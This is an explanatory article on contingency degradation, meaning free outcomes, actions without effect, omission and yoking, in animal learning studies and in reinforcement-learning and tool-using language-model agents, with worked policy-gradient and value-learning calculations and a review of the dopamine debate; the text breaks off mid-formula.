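# Breaking the link between action and reward in artificial agents: free outcomes and actions without effect

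## Action–outcome contingency and the ways of breaking it

In the psychology of learning, an action–outcome contingency is how much more likely an outcome is when the subject acts than when it does not. The contingency is positive if a rat gets food only by pressing a lever, and zero if the rat is equally likely to get food without pressing, even if food often follows a press. Experimenters weaken contingencies after training, a procedure called contingency degradation, to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of the outcome. Programmers can make the same change to the environment of an artificial agent, such as a small program that has learned to play a game or a language model that does office work by calling software tools. The agent may continue the action after it has stopped affecting the outcome, but this persistence alone does not show why the agent continues.

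Psychologists usually measure contingency as a difference between two conditional probabilities and write it ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

The vertical bar means "given". A positive ΔP means the action makes the outcome more likely, zero means it makes no difference, and a negative value means it makes the outcome less likely.

### The rat schedule, second by second

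The formula requires a count of the occasions when the animal did not act, but a rat alone with a lever can press at any moment, so there are no obvious occasions to count. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, addressed this by dividing time into one-second intervals and setting one probability of water for seconds with a press and another for seconds without. Fifty-seven rats first learned to press under a strongly positive contingency. Hammond then moved them to weaker, zero or negative contingencies, and their pressing declined.

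*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (Halbout, Liu and Ostlund, 2016) uses a version of the method common in the field, in which the first press in any second has a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. As long as pellets come only from pressing, the contingency is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. The experimenters then add free outcomes, which are rewards that arrive without the action. In each second without a press, the dispenser now drops a pellet with probability 0.05, so the contingency becomes 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

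A little algebra shows what this does to the rat's income. Let *f* be the share of seconds in which the rat presses. The expected number of pellets per second is

*f* × P(outcome | action) + (1 − *f*) × P(outcome | no action) = P(outcome | no action) + *f* × ΔP

so ΔP is the slope of the line that relates income to pressing. Take a session of 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds. Before the change, a rat that presses in half of the seconds earns 30 pellets on average, a rat that presses in a quarter of them earns 15, and a rat that never presses earns nothing. Afterwards each of them gets about 60. Pressing takes effort, so the best response is to stop.

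A press is still exactly as likely as before to be followed immediately by a pellet, which is the reason for using this procedure. Hammond pointed out that the decline under a zero contingency therefore cannot be extinction, the fading of a response that is no longer rewarded. A learning process that strengthens whatever the animal did just before a reward is also as likely as before to strengthen pressing at each press. An animal that stops pressing has picked up on what happens when it does nothing.

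### Two actions and two outcomes

Free food may reduce pressing for reasons other than the change in contingency, such as the rat being less hungry or spending its time at the food tray. To control for these, experimenters train two actions for two different outcomes and give only one of the outcomes free. In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, a review of the brain circuits behind voluntary and habitual action, Balleine credits work he published with Anthony Dickinson in 1998 with the finding that changing the relation between one action and its outcome does not affect other actions.

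In the study by Halbout and colleagues, one lever earned grain pellets and the other earned chocolate pellets, in separate daily sessions. During degradation, half of the rats got free grain in both sessions and half got free chocolate in both. For a rat given free grain, the contingency on the grain lever is zero, because grain comes at the same rate with or without a press. The contingency on the chocolate lever stays at 0.05, because chocolate never comes without a press. Free grain distracts the rat and reduces its hunger in both sessions, which should lower pressing on the two levers about equally. A drop on the grain lever alone therefore suggests that the loss of contingency caused it.

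A rat in this design could grow tired of grain in particular, but Halbout and colleagues' main measure makes that explanation less likely. Between training sessions, they ran a five-minute test with both levers available and no pellets of either kind.

In *Controlling one's world*, Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure for marmosets, which touched a cross on a screen for fruit juice. A touch on the left earned one juice and a touch on the right earned another. Each block of testing began with two ordinary sessions, one per juice, followed by two in which the animals also received free juice. The free juice was the same as the earned juice in one of these sessions and different in the other. The marmosets responded less only when the two were the same. Because drinking takes time away from touching, the experimenters subtracted ten seconds per reward from the session length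 before calculating response rates.

The marmoset schedule weakened the contingency without abolishing it. In Duan and colleagues' example, the probability of reward was 0.1 in a second with a touch and 0.067 in a second without one, giving a contingency of 0.033. They set the rate of free rewards separately for each animal, high enough for it to notice but low enough that it would not drink its fill and stop responding.

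### The simpler mouse version, and four ways to break the link

Many mouse laboratories use a shorter procedure. In *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in mice*, Pitts, Li and Gourley (2018) trained mice to poke their noses into two holes for food pellets. On one test day only one hole was open, and about every second poke produced a pellet. The next day only the other hole was open, and pellets arrived at the rate the same mouse had earned them the day before, whether or not it poked. *Inhibiting Rho kinase promotes goal-directed decision making* describes a similar procedure that adds a final choice between both holes, without food.

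The contingency is zero here too, but it is achieved differently. In the mouse version, the overall supply of food stays the same, but pellets no longer follow pokes except by coincidence. In the rat version, food still follows presses, and the overall supply can rise. A mouse that slows down may have noticed that food comes anyway, or its poking may have faded because food no longer follows it. A rat that presses every second cannot detect the change in schedule, because it never experiences a second without a press, whereas a mouse that pokes without pause will find that its pokes no longer produce food.

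Four manipulations account for most of these arrangements. In the table, a press paid with probability 0.05 during training, and waiting paid nothing.

| Manipulation | Chance of reward with the action | Chance without it | ΔP | Overall reward rate | Action and reward close in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free outcomes added | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Rises, then stays flat whatever the subject does | Yes, as before |
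| Action without effect (extinction) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Falls to nothing | No |
| Omission schedule | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Falls with every action | No |
| Yoking | The partner's rate | The partner's rate | 0 | Same as the partner's | Only by coincidence |

An action without effect is one the subject can still take but that no longer changes anything. When no reward comes from elsewhere either, psychologists call this extinction, and the best response is to stop and try something else. Of the four ways of breaking the contingency, extinction is usually the easiest to notice, because the reward stops too. The mouse procedure combines an action without effect with free food.

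An omission schedule delivers reward only if the subject withholds the action. Typically, food arrives every 20 seconds and each press restarts the clock. Stopping is then the best response even if pressing takes no effort, which is not true of the zero contingencies in the table. Balleine treats omission as the far end of the same scale. As the experimenter raises the chance of free reward, the contingency shrinks to zero, and beyond that point the action prevents the outcome, which should suppress responding even faster. Usage varies, and *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "degraded" to a negative contingency. Participants pressed keys for coins. During training, a press earned a coin with probability 0.6 and waiting earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, a press still earned a coin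 with probability 0.6, but waiting earned one with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. This is milder than omission because a press still often earned a coin.

In a yoked experiment, one subject earns rewards by acting, and a second, yoked subject receives the same rewards at the same moments, whatever it does. The yoked subject serves as a control. Both get the same outcomes but only the first can influence them, so a difference in their behaviour comes from that influence. Yoked experiments with shocks instead of food produced the classic work on learned helplessness, the passivity that some animals show after shocks they could not stop. Pitts and colleagues in effect yoked each mouse to its own previous session. A yoked subject has no reason to act if acting has any downside, but coincidences can mislead it in a short session. They may also have misled Skinner's pigeons, which got food every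 15 seconds whatever they did and developed stereotyped routines (recounted in Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971).

### From persistence to habit

If responding falls after the break, animal researchers conclude that the action was goal-directed, meaning that the animal performed it because of what it led to. If responding persists, they conclude that the action was a habit, triggered by the situation through past repetition or reinforcement, regardless of its present result. The companion test, outcome devaluation, lowers the value of the outcome without changing the contingency, for instance by letting a rat eat its fill of one kind of pellet before giving it the levers again.

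Animals persist under the conditions where habit theory predicts they will, which partly supports this reading. In one experiment by Pitts and colleagues, untreated control mice poked less when the link between poking and food was broken after initial training. They then had four more days on a schedule that made food available only at random intervals, averaging a minute, so faster poking earned little extra. When the link was broken again, they kept poking. Evidence from the brain also supports this reading. Balleine reports that rats with damage to the prelimbic region of the prefrontal cortex, like rats acting from habit, do not change their behavior in either test.

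The inference from persistence back to habit is much weaker. Halbout and colleagues tested whether repeated cocaine makes rats rigid by comparing two cocaine groups with a saline group, ten rats in each. All three groups passed the devaluation test, favouring the lever whose pellet they had not just eaten their fill of, so the saline rats were goal-directed by that standard. Yet after ten days of contingency degradation, the saline rats still showed no preference for the lever that affected pellet delivery over the one that no longer did. Only the cocaine groups had learned to avoid the ineffective lever. Halbout and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of pellet were too alike for fast learning, and they note that the effect takes many sessions to appear in some studies. They also cite evidence that free food can itself prompt pressing and so mask what the animal has learned. Under either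 explanation, "habit" is a poor description of the saline rats' persistence.

Experiments with people raise a different difficulty. In the first of three experiments by Molinero and colleagues, participants practised one key press for coins in 24 two-minute blocks and another in only six, over three days. When the contingency became negative, the heavily practised press did not persist more than the other, as it should have if repetition builds habits. Participants had been responding in about 90 per cent of the available seconds with either key. In the test they dropped to 38 per cent for the heavily practised key and 36 per cent for the other, and the statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by about seven to one. The individuals who did keep pressing tended to be those who still rated the press as a cause of the coins. Molinero and colleagues count such presses as goal-directed,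 because the person is still pursuing the reward, but with a false belief about how to get it. Three days may also be too short to build a habit that strong, as they concede in part.

How much a subject should press also depends on the effort of pressing. As long as ΔP is above zero, each additional press adds to the expected reward, so a subject for whom pressing takes no effort should keep pressing at full speed. Molinero and colleagues raise this objection to *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019), in which people pressed a space bar for 25-pence rewards in one-second steps. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed more than healthy participants although they understood the contingencies equally well, which looked like habit overriding knowledge. But the excess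 appeared mainly in blocks where the contingency was low but still positive, so more presses meant more money. The objection applies equally to the marmoset schedule at 0.033. If touching the screen took no effort, the animals that slowed down were giving up juice.

### The same breaks in artificial agents

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, an agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions. Its policy is its rule for choosing, usually a set of probabilities for the possible actions given what the agent observes. The reward is a number that the environment or a scoring program returns, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. Value is the total future reward expected from a situation, or from taking a particular action in it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out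 which earlier actions caused a reward. Many algorithms solve it crudely, by crediting actions with the reward that follows them.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes an influential proposal by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues that links these terms to the animal research. In the proposal, habit corresponds to model-free learning, which stores how much reward actions have brought without predicting their outcomes. Goal-directed action corresponds to model-based learning, which predicts the outcomes of actions and uses those predictions to choose.

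A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical parameters called weights, which developers often stop updating once training ends. An agent with frozen weights can adapt to a change only through what it reads or remembers during the task. Language models normally work this way when people use them.

Two examples can illustrate all four manipulations. In a simple grid game, an agent can pull a lever, and each pull has a 0.05 chance of dropping a coin worth one point. In an online shop, a language model reads complaints about late parcels and calls a refund tool, and the developers score each case by whether the customer got the money.

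The programmer adds free outcomes to the game by letting a coin fall with probability 0.05 on every step without a pull. In the shop, the company starts refunding all late parcels automatically. Calling the tool still brings a refund, but the customer also gets one if the agent doesn't call it.

To create an action without effect, a programmer can disconnect a lever but leave it on the screen. Similarly, a refund tool can accept a call and report success without moving any money. A tool call that looks successful but didn't do what the agent asked is called a silent failure. If the tool returned an error message instead, the call would still have no effect, but the model could detect the failure.

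Under an omission schedule, the game drops a coin after every 20 steps without a pull, and each pull restarts the count. In the shop, an automatic refund goes out at midnight unless a tool call has flagged the order for manual review, which stalls the refund. In both cases, acting delays the desired outcome, so the agent should leave the lever or the tool alone.

In yoking, two agents play separate copies of the game, and the second receives coins at the steps where the first earned them. With language models, yoking fits most naturally into training, where two models answer the same complaints and the second receives the scores that the first one's answers earned, regardless of what it writes.

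Satiety and effort affect animals in these experiments, but artificial agents have neither by default. A point is worth as much to an agent after a thousand points as before, so the agent does not become sated. The absence of effort matters more. A rat with free pellets has a reason to stop pressing the lever because pressing is work. In the grid game with free coins, every policy earns 0.05 points per step, so pulling the lever forever is as good as standing still unless the designer subtracts points for pulls or gives the agent something better to do with the step.

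For a rat, the food pellet is both the event that the press produces and the reward that shapes later pressing. In the shop these are separate, since the refund is an event in the world and the score is a number in a training program. Developers can break the link to either one while leaving the other intact. Once the weights are frozen, the score no longer changes the model. If the refund tool stops working then, the model can detect the failure only from its input, such as an unchanged account balance or a second complaint from the same customer.

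## What learning algorithms do when reward no longer depends on the action

Many artificial agents keep acting as before when reward no longer depends on the action, because their learning rules change behaviour only when one action earns more than another. At zero contingency, all actions earn the same. A rat that keeps pressing a useless lever seems to call for an explanation such as habit. For these agents, the absence of pressure to stop is the null case, and habit or mistaken credit is worth invoking only for persistence that it does not explain.

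### Why the average update is zero

Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the policy's parameters directly, in whatever direction raises the expected reward. In the simplest version, the program takes an action *a*, receives a reward *R*, and changes each parameter θ ("theta") as follows:

change in θ = α × *R* × ∂ log π(*a*)/∂θ

Here π(*a*) is the probability the policy gives action *a* in the current situation, and α is the step size, a small number that the programmer chooses. Moving θ in the direction of the last factor makes *a* more likely, so a large reward strengthens the preceding action more than a small one does.

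Suppose now that reward is independent of the action. The average reward E[*R*] is then the same for every action and comes out of the sum:

average change in θ = α × E[*R*] × Σ π(*a*) × ∂ log π(*a*)/∂θ = α × E[*R*] × ∂(Σ π(*a*))/∂θ = 0

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to zero. The size of the average reward makes no difference. In a task with many steps, *R* stands for all the reward that follows the action, so the result also requires that the action not affect later situations that matter for reward.

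Suppose an agent can either press a lever or wait, and presses with probability *p*. A softmax policy, which turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities, needs only one parameter θ here, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With a step size of 1, a press followed by one point raises θ by 1 − *p*, and a wait followed by one point lowers it by *p*. If *p* is 0.99, the agent presses on average 99 times for every wait. Each rewarded press raises θ by 0.01 and each rewarded wait lowers it by 0.99, so the changes cancel on average.

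Under free outcomes, the updates cancel only on average, so θ still wanders at random. The average squared step is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5 and very small near 0 and 1, so a policy that wanders close to certainty tends to stay there for a long time. If the reward stops altogether, which is usually the easiest break for a rat to notice, this learner does not change at all, because *R* is zero and so is every update.

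Most practical versions subtract a baseline from the reward, typically an estimate of the average reward in that situation. The difference is an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is expected to do than the policy's average in the same situation. When reward suddenly stops, the baseline is too high for a while, so the estimated advantage is negative. It is equally negative for every action, so the average update is still zero. A short run at *p* = 0.99 would mostly show small decreases in the probability of pressing, because the large increases come only when the agent waits, which it rarely does.

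When the two actions do differ in value, the same calculation gives

average change in θ = α × *p*(1 − *p*) × gap

where the gap is the expected reward for pressing minus the expected reward for waiting. A cost for each press makes the gap negative at zero contingency, and pressing declines.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out, also moves the policy. Programmers add it so that the agent keeps trying different actions. In the two-action case, it changes the gap to (gap − βθ), where β is the weight of the bonus. At *p* = 0.99, θ is about 4.6, so a bonus with a weight of 0.01 has nearly half the effect of a 0.1 penalty for pressing. With no penalty, the bonus brings the agent to *p* = 0.5 and holds it there, so the agent never stops pressing. This decline results from the loss of contingency, because reward had been keeping *p* above 0.5.

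### A worked example

The following numbers are calculated for an invented task. During training, a press subtracts 0.1 points and earns 1 point with probability 0.5, so it is worth 0.4 points on average. Waiting earns nothing. Under free outcomes, waiting also earns 1 point with probability 0.5. When the action has no effect, neither earns a point. Under omission, only waiting earns a point, again with probability 0.5.

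| Arrangement | Value of pressing | Value of waiting | Gap | Updates to indifference from *p* = 0.90 | Updates to indifference from *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | – | – |
| Free outcomes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 133 | 1,082 |
| Action without effect | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 133 | 1,082 |
| Omission | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 22 | 180 |

The last two columns describe a softmax policy with a step size of 1 that follows the average update exactly, as a learner would if it averaged over a very large number of trials before each change. Indifference means *p* = 0.5. Treating the small steps as a smooth curve gives the formula

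updates ≈ (*o* − 1/*o* + 2 ln *o*) / (α × size of the gap)

where *o* is the starting odds of pressing, *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds are 9 at *p* = 0.90 and 99 at *p* = 0.99.

This learner's average update depends only on the difference in expected reward between the two actions. That difference is the same whether outcomes are free or the action has no effect, so the learner's responding declines at the same speed in both cases. Hammond chose free outcomes because they distinguish a loss of contingency from extinction, but they don't do so for this learner.

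Recovery from a press probability of 0.99 is slow because the policy is saturated, meaning that its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 at a probability of 0.90 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, so the same penalty for pressing moves θ about nine times more slowly. Starting from 0.999, the policy would take about 10,100 updates to return to indifference.

The same factor slows training. Starting from indifference, with a gap of 0.4, the policy needs about 33 updates to reach 0.90 and about 270 to reach 0.99. Returning to indifference always takes four times as long as training did, because the gap is then a quarter of the size. Persistence therefore grows in direct proportion to the amount of training. Researchers treat this pattern in animals as a mark of habit. The softmax policy produces it with one parameter, one learning rule and no habit system, so reproducing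 the pattern is not enough to justify adding a habit system to a simulation of overtraining.

### Learners that store action values

Other algorithms store an estimated value for each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. After each trial, a simple version moves the chosen action's estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward just received. Suppose this fraction, the learning rate, is 0.1, and training has brought the estimates to their correct values of 0.4 for pressing and 0 for waiting.

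If the action stops having any effect, each press returns −0.1. After *n* presses, the estimated value of pressing is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9^*n*, which falls below zero after the sixteenth press. The agent then switches to waiting.

Free outcomes leave the estimate for pressing at 0.4, because pressing still yields as much as before. Only the estimate for waiting is out of date, and only waiting can correct it. On average, that estimate rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) after *n* waits and passes 0.4 at the sixteenth. An agent that waits at random on 5 per cent of trials would need about 320 trials to reach that point. An agent that never waits would go on pressing indefinitely, since its presses bring the same results as before, as they did for the rat that presses in every second.

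This learner handles omission more easily than free outcomes, because pressing alone gives it enough evidence. Its estimate for pressing falls as fast as it does when pressing has no effect, and the occasional rewarded wait makes it switch slightly earlier, at about 14 trials.

The value learner thus drops an action without effect about twenty times sooner than it responds to free outcomes, while the policy-gradient learner treats the two alike. Overtraining has no effect on the value learner. Once its estimate for pressing has settled at 0.4, another thousand training trials don't change the estimate, and the learner still drops the action after sixteen ineffective presses. How long an agent persists under each manipulation can therefore depend on the algorithm and the amount of exploration. Its persistence doesn't show whether it represents the outcome of its action.

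### Frozen policies

All of these calculations assume that learning continues after the break, but many tests of artificial agents freeze the weights first. If the policy also has no memory, its action probabilities depend only on what it currently observes. A disconnected lever that looks the same produces the same observation, so the agent presses it at the same rate as before. Because the agent could not have responded differently, the result doesn't count as a pass or a failure.

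A frozen policy can even appear to pass the test. Suppose it learned in training to pick up any coin on the floor before pressing again. Free coins would then reduce its pressing because it would have more coins to pick up, even if the contingency were intact and the extra coins came from somewhere else.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different consequences. Its simplest example is a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The existing thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because training in a changed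 environment would produce a different policy, but the learned policy is generally not an agent once it is frozen.

They also distinguish interventions by when they occur. A pre-policy intervention occurs before the policy is selected, so it can affect which policy is selected. A post-policy intervention occurs afterwards, when the policy can no longer change. Retraining a game-playing agent with free coins is a pre-policy contingency test, and it tests the training process. Adding free coins after training is a post-policy test, which can reveal adaptation only if the policy's actions can depend on current or past events in the task.

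In the main example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and choosing left 30 per cent. If the chance of slipping rises to 0.5, the choice no longer affects the mouse's chance of getting the cheese. Each option succeeds half of the time, and both are optimal. A mouse that keeps choosing right in this case still counts as an agent under their definition. To prove that their method identifies agents correctly, they have to assume that an agent facing such a tie always picks the first option in a fixed order of preference. Without that assumption, an agent could switch for no reason and the switch would look like adaptation.

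Their method uses an action without effect to confirm that a choice is goal-directed. Moving the cheese should change what the mouse chooses, but not once the experimenter has cut every effect of that choice. If the mouse then stops responding to the cheese's location, this is evidence that it responded earlier because it was pursuing the cheese.

### Rats with prefrontal damage

Researchers have tested learning rules of this kind against animal behavior. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment on rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that includes the prelimbic area. They analyzed 12 rats with damage and 16 controls given sham surgery. All had learned to press a lever for food that became available about once a minute, and both groups pressed at similar rates, roughly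 13 to 16 times a minute.

The experimenters then put half of each group on a 20-second omission schedule. They yoked each remaining rat to one of these, so that it received the same supply of food regardless of what it did. This zero-contingency condition had eight controls and six damaged rats.

Over the session, the controls reduced their pressing under both arrangements. The damaged rats reduced it under omission, so they were evidently not inflexible in general. At zero contingency they did not reduce it significantly, and they were still pressing at a high rate the next day in a test without food. A second experiment ruled out trouble with delays as a simple explanation, because damaged rats adjusted normally when the interval between press and food gradually lengthened.

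In the worked example, the gap is six times as large under omission as under zero contingency, so a learner that responds slowly to small differences could stop pressing under omission but appear stuck under zero contingency. This could explain the damaged rats' behavior, but it fits poorly with the controls, which slowed down about equally in both conditions. The damaged rats also pressed more, so free pellets tended to arrive sooner after a press than they did for the controls, typically after 0.94 seconds rather than 1.54. Their continued pressing thus produced more of the coincidences that make pressing look effective.

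Dutech, Coutureau and Marchand (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches to Instrumental Contingency Degradation in Rats*, tried to reproduce these results with SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), an algorithm that stores values for actions in particular situations. It updates each value from the reward received and the value of the next action taken. A rat's time in the box isn't already divided into states, so the researchers had to define them. One model described the rat's situation by fading traces of recent events, such as a press or the click of the pellet dispenser. The other used only the latest one or two events and ignored any more than five seconds old.

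The researchers ran each model on every rat's actual sequence of actions and rewards, rather than letting the model choose its own actions. The model updated its values as the sequence went on, and the researchers compared its predicted action probabilities with what the rat did. The trace model fitted the zero-contingency session poorly. The event model's predictions shifted slightly in the right direction but did not reproduce the large fall in the control rats' pressing. Neither model's predictions distinguished the control rats from the damaged rats.

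Dutech and colleagues blamed the algorithm, arguing that free food arrives when the rat is not pressing and that SARSA cannot revise the value of an action the animal has not recently performed. The worked example shows that this objection goes too far. A value learner can come to prefer waiting by raising its estimate for waiting, without lowering its estimate for pressing. But this requires waiting to be one of its available actions. The researchers counted a wait whenever more than 2.5 seconds passed between actions, a rule they called "somewhat artificial".

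A year later, the same researchers got a different result with a SARSA model based on sequences of events. *A reinforcement learning approach to instrumental contingency degradation in rats* (Dutech, Coutureau and Marchand, 2011) reports that the model captured the time course of learning and the difference in how the two groups adapted, using the same parameters for both. The researchers concluded that simple algorithms with low learning rates can largely account for the behaviour. They also concluded that the damaged rats differed mainly in that they checked the food tray less often after a press and at first failed to detect weak changes in contingency.

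The earlier failure therefore does not show that this class of algorithm cannot adapt to a zero contingency. The later success is also limited evidence, because the model again received the rats' own behaviour as input. A group that kept pressing gave the model a different history from a group that stopped, and this difference alone could make the predictions differ. In their first paper, the researchers had named the stronger test, which is to let the model choose its own actions.

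### The dispute over dopamine

The definition of states also lies at the centre of a dispute about dopamine, a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists believe carries a learning signal. SARSA belongs to a broader family called temporal-difference learning, in which each update depends on a prediction error:

δ = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the current state

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On the standard account, dopamine neurons signal δ, so they fire in a burst when a cue predicts reward, because the cue suddenly raises the value of the situation.

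The experiments in this dispute break the link between a cue and a reward, and the animal does not have to act to get the reward, so their logic only partly applies to actions. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice with an odour that was followed by water 75 per cent of the time. Other trials had either a second odour that predicted nothing or no odour. For one group, they then began giving water on 75 per cent of the trials without an odour. This reduced the first odour's ΔP from 0.75 to 0.25. The mice licked less in anticipation when they smelled that odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank.

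Another group received the same extra water, but a third odour signalled it. The ΔP of the original odour was also 0.25 for this group, yet the mice kept licking for it as before, and the dopamine response shrank much less. ΔP alone therefore cannot explain the behaviour. Fullness is also an unlikely cause, since both groups drank the same amount.

Temporal-difference models fail to explain these data if they assign no states to the time between trials. They predict no change because the sequence from odour to water is the same as before. If the time between trials has its own states, unannounced water raises their value. The odour then adds less to what the mouse already expects, so δ at the odour falls. Announced water raises the value of these states by less, because it is one step further away from them and is discounted by γ.

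Qian and colleagues' most accurate hand-designed model divides the waiting period into an early and a late state, and assumes that the animal grows steadily more confident that the next trial is near. They also trained small recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward in time, using only prediction errors and the sequence of odours and rewards. These networks developed similar internal states without being given them.

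*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rival model called ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". A prospective learner estimates how often reward follows a cue, whereas ANCCR starts by estimating how often the cue came before a reward, compared with how often the cue occurs overall. Free rewards weaken that relation because many rewards now arrive without the cue. According to Jeong and colleagues, dopamine signals the resulting causal link rather than a prediction error.

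An experiment with two cues and two rewards, the counterpart of the two-lever experiments, supports ANCCR. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained rats with one sound that was followed by grain pellets and another that was followed by sugar water, each with probability 0.5. They then gave one of the rewards free between trials. Visits to the food port and dopamine responses fell more for the sound whose reward was now free. A standard temporal-difference model cannot produce this difference because it adds both rewards into a single value, so a free reward raises the value of the waiting period and weakens the responses to both sounds equally.

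Garr and colleagues also suppressed the activity of dopamine neurons during the free rewards, and the rats still learned to respond less to the affected sound. This is hard to explain if the learning depends on a dopamine prediction error at the free reward. ANCCR reproduced this result and most of the others, but its predictions depended heavily on its parameters. For example, only about 20 per cent of the simulated parameter settings reproduced the finding that free rewards caused larger dopamine responses than rewards after the cue.

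Qian and colleagues then tested ANCCR on their own experiment. It predicted that announced and unannounced water would weaken the odour's dopamine response about equally, because both add rewards that the original odour did not precede. None of about 21,000 parameter combinations reproduced the observed pattern. They also report that their own models can reproduce Garr and colleagues' findings, much as earlier models did by tracking several predictions in parallel. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, sided with them. The control with announced rewards is a strong argument against ANCCR in its current form, but the suppression experiment is still hard for the prediction-error account to explain.

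Qian and colleagues suggest that their approach could in principle explain actions as well as cues. They point out that the advantage used in policy-gradient methods compares an action with what would otherwise be expected, and that under ideal conditions it equals the action's causal effect. However, this expectation is the policy's own average, which already includes the action. For a saturated policy with a press probability of 0.99, the advantage of pressing is therefore only 1 per cent of the gap between pressing and waiting, or −0.001 under free outcomes in the worked example.

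Actions raise the same problem of reward identity as the two sounds. *Contingency degradation in humans* (Morris, Dezfouli and colleagues, 2015), a conference abstract that was not peer reviewed, reports that when people had only one action available, free outcomes made them perform it less, whether or not those outcomes were the same kind as the earned ones. When people had two actions to choose from, free outcomes reduced only the action that earned the same kind. Morris and colleagues consider this inconsistent with both model-free and model-based reinforcement learning, because both choose actions by the amount of reward. The objection applies to any agent whose training signal is a single number. If chocolate and grain pellets are each worth one point, free chocolate gives the agent no reason to treat the lever that earns grain differently from the lever that earns chocolate.

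## Persistence as habit

Animal researchers define a habit as an action that a situation triggers regardless of what the action now produces. This definition covers almost every trained policy. The softmax policy with one parameter, for example, presses a lever because reward once made pressing more likely, and it has no representation of an outcome. The habit explanation therefore has content only if it refers to a distinct part of the agent that practice strengthens, that makes the agent more likely to choose the practised action, and that an experimenter could remove while the rest of the agent goes on learning.

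This version of the explanation makes three predictions. Persistence should grow with the amount of earlier training, because the habit has had longer to build. It should appear at first under free outcomes, omission, yoking and actions without effect, because the habit does not depend on what the action currently produces. Removing the habit component should reduce it.

### Habits built from repetition alone

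*Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) objects to the common practice of modelling habits as model-free learning. A model-free learner still chooses actions by the reward it expects from them, which the traditional idea of a habit rules out. In the paper's own model, an action becomes habitual simply because the agent has recently taken it.

A rule of this kind stores a habit strength *H*, between 0 and 1, for every action in every situation. After each choice the strengths change as follows:

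action just taken: new *H* = old *H* + α × (1 − old *H*)

every other action: new *H* = old *H* − α × old *H*

Here α is the learning rate, and the equation has no reward term. The strength of pressing is therefore a running average of how often the agent has recently pressed. With an α of 0.01, a hundred presses in a row raise it from 0 to 0.63, and five hundred raise it to 0.99. Further practice adds almost nothing, so the effect of training on persistence should level off, whereas for the saturated softmax policy that effect keeps growing in proportion to training.

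Alongside the habits, a goal-directed controller learns what each action produces and favours the one with the better result. An arbiter weighs the two against each other. In the simplest form,

drive towards an action = *w* × habit strength + (1 − *w*) × goal-directed value

where *w* is the weight on habit, and the agent tends to choose the action with the larger drive. Suppose the lever now stops paying. The goal-directed controller learns this from a few unrewarded presses and begins to favour the alternative. The habit still favours the lever, and every press that it causes strengthens it again. It weakens only when the agent does something else, and then by just 1 per cent of its value each time.

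Miller and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses between pressing a lever and "leisure", meaning anything else a rat might do. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) later used the same set-up in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*. During training, pressing earned 1 point half of the time and leisure earned a sure 0.1. In the simulation of contingency degradation, the agent kept pressing for longer if it had trained for longer, as the habit explanation predicts. In the omission version, pressing earned nothing and leisure often earned the large reward as well. The two changes are identical under the habit rule. If an agent stops pressing sooner under omission, the goal-directed controller must be responsible, because leisure is now much more valuable than pressing.

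### A habit that depends on reward

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, keep reward in the habit system and change the account of goal-directed control instead. They start from a difference between two reward schedules. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Dickinson and colleagues compared the two in 1983, using yoking to give both groups of rats the same probability of food per press. When they made the food unattractive, only the ratio-trained rats pressed less. The result was the same when they matched the overall rate of food instead.

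The two schedules still differ in how much extra food a rat gains by pressing faster. If *B* is the rate of pressing and *Y* the rate of food, then

ratio schedule: *Y* = *nB*

interval schedule: *Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*)

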